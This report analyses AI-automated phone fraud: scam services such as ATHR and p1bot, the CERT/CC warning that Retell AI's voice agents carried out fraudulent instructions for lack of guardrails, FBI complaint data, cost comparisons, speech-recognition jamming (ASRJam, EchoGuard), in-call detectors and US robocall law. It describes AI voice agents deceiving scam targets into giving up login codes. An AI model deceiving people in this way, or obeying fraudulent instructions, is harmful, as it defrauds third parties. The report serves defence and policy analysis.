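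This design avoids the main weakness of the University of Illinois agent, which had to transcribe spoken passwords and often got them wrong. ATHR's targets type their passwords, so its agent has to understand little more than some expected answers and six digits.

The code is useless until someone enters it on the real site, which usually has to happen within minutes. Abnormal AI does not describe software that does this, and the controls for switching pages are built for a human operator, so its claim that ATHR "automates the entire interaction" is safest to read as referring only to the conversation.

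Abnormal AI reports no test calls and no interviews with victims. One dashboard showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but the company does not say how many of them the AI agent handled or whether any ended in a theft. It names the text-to-speech model but no LLM, so it is hard to judge how well the agent responds when a target goes off script. The company also sells the kind of email monitoring it recommends as the best defence. Its account is good evidence of what ATHR offers buyers, but gives almost no indication of how often the AI agent succeeds.

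A cheaper service, p1bot, automates less than ATHR, whose AI voice agent is said to hold the conversation itself. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* reports that p1bot costs $399 a month and lets a criminal play clips in a synthetic voice during a call, so that it sounds like a bank's automated menu. The criminal prepares the clips and chooses when to play them. Mirage Security, a security company, worked this out from p1bot's exposed code, without placing any calls.

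### Misuse of ordinary calling platforms

Criminals may not need a criminal supplier, because many companies sell voice agents for customer service and appointments. The winners of DEF CON's 2025 contest built their bot on such a platform. In November 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises software flaws, warned about one of these companies, Retell AI. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, states that Retell's agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, had too few limits on what customers could make them do. Someone with little technical knowledge could therefore use them to make large numbers of fraudulent calls.

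CERT/CC had notified Retell in August and four other companies (Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi) in September. It listed all five as "unknown", meaning it had not established whether they were affected, and had not received a statement from any of them. The note still contained no vendor statements in April 2026. The companies may have tightened their controls without telling CERT/CC, so the lack of statements is weak evidence that nothing changed.

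The case is unusual for a vulnerability note. A vulnerability is usually a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's data. Here the attacker is a paying customer who uses the product for its normal function, holding phone conversations, and the person harmed is a third party who never signed up for the product. There is no faulty version to replace, and the note describes no test that would show when Retell had fixed the problem.

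The note's title uses the label "excessive agency", which normally describes a model with more permissions or independence than its task requires. A scammer's agent needs no unusual permissions or independence. It talks to people as a receptionist's agent does, and the harm comes from what it has been told to say.

There is still a case for the note. If a platform forbids fraud but its software carries out a plainly fraudulent instruction, a safeguard has failed. Microsoft's red team likewise listed insufficient safety training as the weakness in its own test. Outsiders who discover such a failure need somewhere to report it, and CERT/CC gives the company private notice first and leaves a public record if the company does not answer. But fixing the problem is more like a bank's work against money laundering than issuing a software patch, because the platform has to keep checking who its customers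 are and what they are doing.

Some of the note's advice reflects this. Kriplani recommends human approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks, which would hinder a mass calling campaign far more than a dentist's appointment line. The advice to the public, to avoid giving sensitive data to an AI voice agent, is less useful because it works only if people know they are talking to one.

### How common automated scam calls are

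No published count separates calls in which software holds the conversation from other phone fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The AI-related complaints include cases involving fake profiles, written messages, cloned voices and celebrity videos, and the report gives no separate figure for automated calls.

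| Type of crime | All complaints | Linked to AI | Share | Losses in AI-linked complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
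| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-linked losses, and much of it takes place in written messages and on fake trading sites. Tech support and government impersonation scams, the types most similar to the calls in experiments on automated voice scams, together account for 3%. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims a little over $5 million. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's counts.

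These figures could be far too low, because they depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. More convincing synthetic voices would lower the count further. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 figures cannot show whether there is a trend.

Other statistics have similar problems. According to *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos* (Blake, 2026), police there classed about one in six of some 17,000 fraud reports as AI-aided impersonation. That is roughly eight times the FBI's share, but the gap probably has more to do with what each force counts than with any difference between Toronto and the United States. The security company CrowdStrike's figure of a 442% rise in vishing during 2024 includes human callers.

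Statistics on robocalls are better, but they aren't limited to scams or to calls that use language models. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, cite an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in the United States in 2025. They also collected 8.7 million call records from over 100,000 phone numbers set up to attract such calls. Their definition covers any unsolicited call with a prerecorded or artificial voice, whether the machine plays a recording or answers questions. Their abstract attributes $1.1 billion in reported US losses to robocalls, but the Federal Trade Commission figure behind it covers all phone fraud, including calls from people.

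At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who leads work on criminal groups at TD Bank, demonstrated several tools used by criminal gangs. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes translation software, a program that drafts replies to suit a victim's profile, and a customer database that sets workers daily targets. Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming", often a trafficked worker, rather than automate attacks.

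Huber was mainly describing long investment scams, in which workers build a relationship with the victim over weeks. A call to get a one-time code from the victim takes minutes and follows a script, so it should be easier to automate. His evidence is therefore compatible with Abnormal AI's.

Cost is another reason to expect more automation. Heiding and colleagues played recordings of scam calls to American adults, or showed them transcripts, and 16.5% complied across five types of scam. When the scam involved a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might comply. Participants rated the best synthetic voices about as persuasive as human ones. Answering a survey is much easier than sending money, so the study's profit calculation assumes few of the people persuaded would pay.

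The blog SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) compares the profits from human and AI scam callers. It assumes that a human caller earns the average US wage of $34.55 an hour and makes 12 attempts an hour, that 0.6% of the people persuaded pay, and that each loses $450. Employing the caller loses about $27 an hour, while several AI voice systems make a profit. On these assumptions, the human brings in about $7.50 an hour. A criminal group that pays its callers less than that can already make money with people, so the comparison with US wages exaggerates how much automation would save it. The savings matter more to a lone criminal with no staff. At $450 a victim, an ATHR buyer would recover the $4,000 fee after about ten victims, before other costs.

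Automated conversations were probably still a small part of phone fraud in 2026. The evidence for this is thin: one detailed account of a product, one expert's view of a different kind of scam, and complaint data that could easily miss automated conversations.

### Jamming the caller's speech recognition

Freddie Grabovski, Gilad Gressel and Yisroel Mirsky presented ASRJam in 2025 as a program for the target's own phone. It interferes during the call, when the caller's software turns the target's speech into text, whereas model refusals are meant to stop a scam before the first call. ASRJam slightly distorts the outgoing voice so that a person can still follow it but speech recognition makes mistakes. The scammer's LLM then replies to something the target did not say.

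Thomas Claburn reported in The Register in June 2025 that the EchoGuard algorithm jams a scammer's speech recogniser by altering the echo of the room, imitating small movements of the microphone and briefly weakening short sounds. Its developers do not need to know which recogniser the scammer uses. In tests on three public collections of speech, it caused more failures than earlier jamming methods in five of the six recognisers. Listeners in a survey also found it the best compromise between clarity and pleasantness, though Claburn notes that the developers did not specify how many people took part.

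EchoGuard was weakest against Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, which was trained on a large amount of noisy audio. On one dataset its success rate was 0.14, which the team describes as one corrupted transcription in six, though it is closer to one in seven. If each of a target's replies independently had that chance of being corrupted, a call with ten replies would have a 78% chance of at least one serious error. One error may not end the scam, because the agent can blame a bad line and ask again, as human callers do.

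The attacker chooses the speech recogniser and would sensibly pick one that copes well with noise. The results are also for software that produces a transcript, so it is unclear from them how well the method would work against models that take in speech directly. Jamming can't distort a password typed into one of ATHR's fake pages, because the password never passes through the microphone. It could also disrupt legitimate voice agents, such as a real bank's, unless the phone can tell which calls to distort. Grabovski told The Register that ASRJam was still a research project and that there were plans to sell it.

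### Warnings during the call

A detector that follows the conversation can warn the target before the damaging request. It looks for the pattern of a scam, so it can work against human callers as well as software. But a call from a real fraud department may begin the same way, with a suspicious payment and some questions about identity. The clearest difference may come only when the caller asks for the code, and a warning is too late once the target has read it out.

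The detector in *SCRIPTMIND* predicts the scammer's next words, which could allow earlier warnings. In the paper's video experiment, one group saw no alerts and two others saw different kinds.

The comparison with a group that saw no alerts is useful, but participants had no money at stake. They could also read the scammer's words on the screen, which a person holding a phone to their ear cannot do. A stronger test would give live alerts during a call and, like the ViKing experiment, measure what people actually disclose.

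False alarms matter too, because most calls are honest. Suppose a detector catches every scam but wrongly flags 2% of honest calls, and a person receives 100 honest calls for each scam. Two of every three warnings would then be wrong, and people might learn to ignore them.

### Checks by platforms and phone companies

Voice companies can cut off scammers who depend on their service. Mirage Security reported p1bot to ElevenLabs, which supplied its synthetic voices, and said that ElevenLabs quickly investigated the abusive accounts and took action. This worked because an outsider had found p1bot and the voices could be traced to accounts. A voice company can't cut off a criminal who runs an open model on their own computer.

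Verifying customers when they sign up is difficult. Seals (2026), in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana*, reports Huber's warning that fraud groups use AI-generated identities to get past the checks banks must make on new customers. A calling platform that asks for the same documents would face the same forgeries. Monitoring accounts after sign-up looks more promising, because a supposed appointment service that calls thousands of strangers and asks for login codes is conspicuous even if it registered under a false identity.

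Since June 2021 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures that helps show whether a call really comes from the number on the screen. Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that it has not been effective, because it cannot fully verify calls that come from abroad or pass through older equipment, and because robocallers have adapted. STIR/SHAKEN gives no protection against callback phishing, where the target dials a number that belongs to the scammer. Calling a number already on file, as in the call-back rule discussed with ViKing, does protect against this.

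### US law on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers may therefore use them only with the consent of the person called, in an emergency, or under another exemption, though the FCC's announcement said more broadly that the ruling made them illegal in robocalls. The National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments* discusses the ruling in the context of AI calls that respond to the person called.

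The FCC's 2024 ruling now carries less weight in court. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* explains that, after the Supreme Court's decision in McLaughlin, judges must consider for themselves whether the FCC's readings fit the statute. The law firm Troutman expects challenges to the 2024 ruling, since a defendant could argue that the cloned voice of a real person is not "artificial". That argument seems weaker for a synthetic voice that isn't cloned from a real person.

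Courts have already rejected another of the FCC's interpretations. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* describes two decisions, one by the Fifth Circuit and one by a federal court in Maryland in March 2026, that telemarketers need consent but not necessarily in writing. Neither decision helps scammers, because they have no consent of any kind.

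The TCPA's consent rule will deter few scammers, because their fraud is already a crime. The law is more useful against identifiable companies that make the calls or help make them. It is poorly suited to ATHR's callback method because it governs calls made to people, and in that method the target makes the call.

Regulators could instead pursue the companies whose tools scammers use, but the Federal Trade Commission has moved away from this. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to a Senate committee for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) cites that decision as part of a wider retreat from holding technology companies accountable. Rytr's product wrote text, but voice platforms raise the same question of how far a company is responsible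 for what a paying customer does with an ordinary tool.
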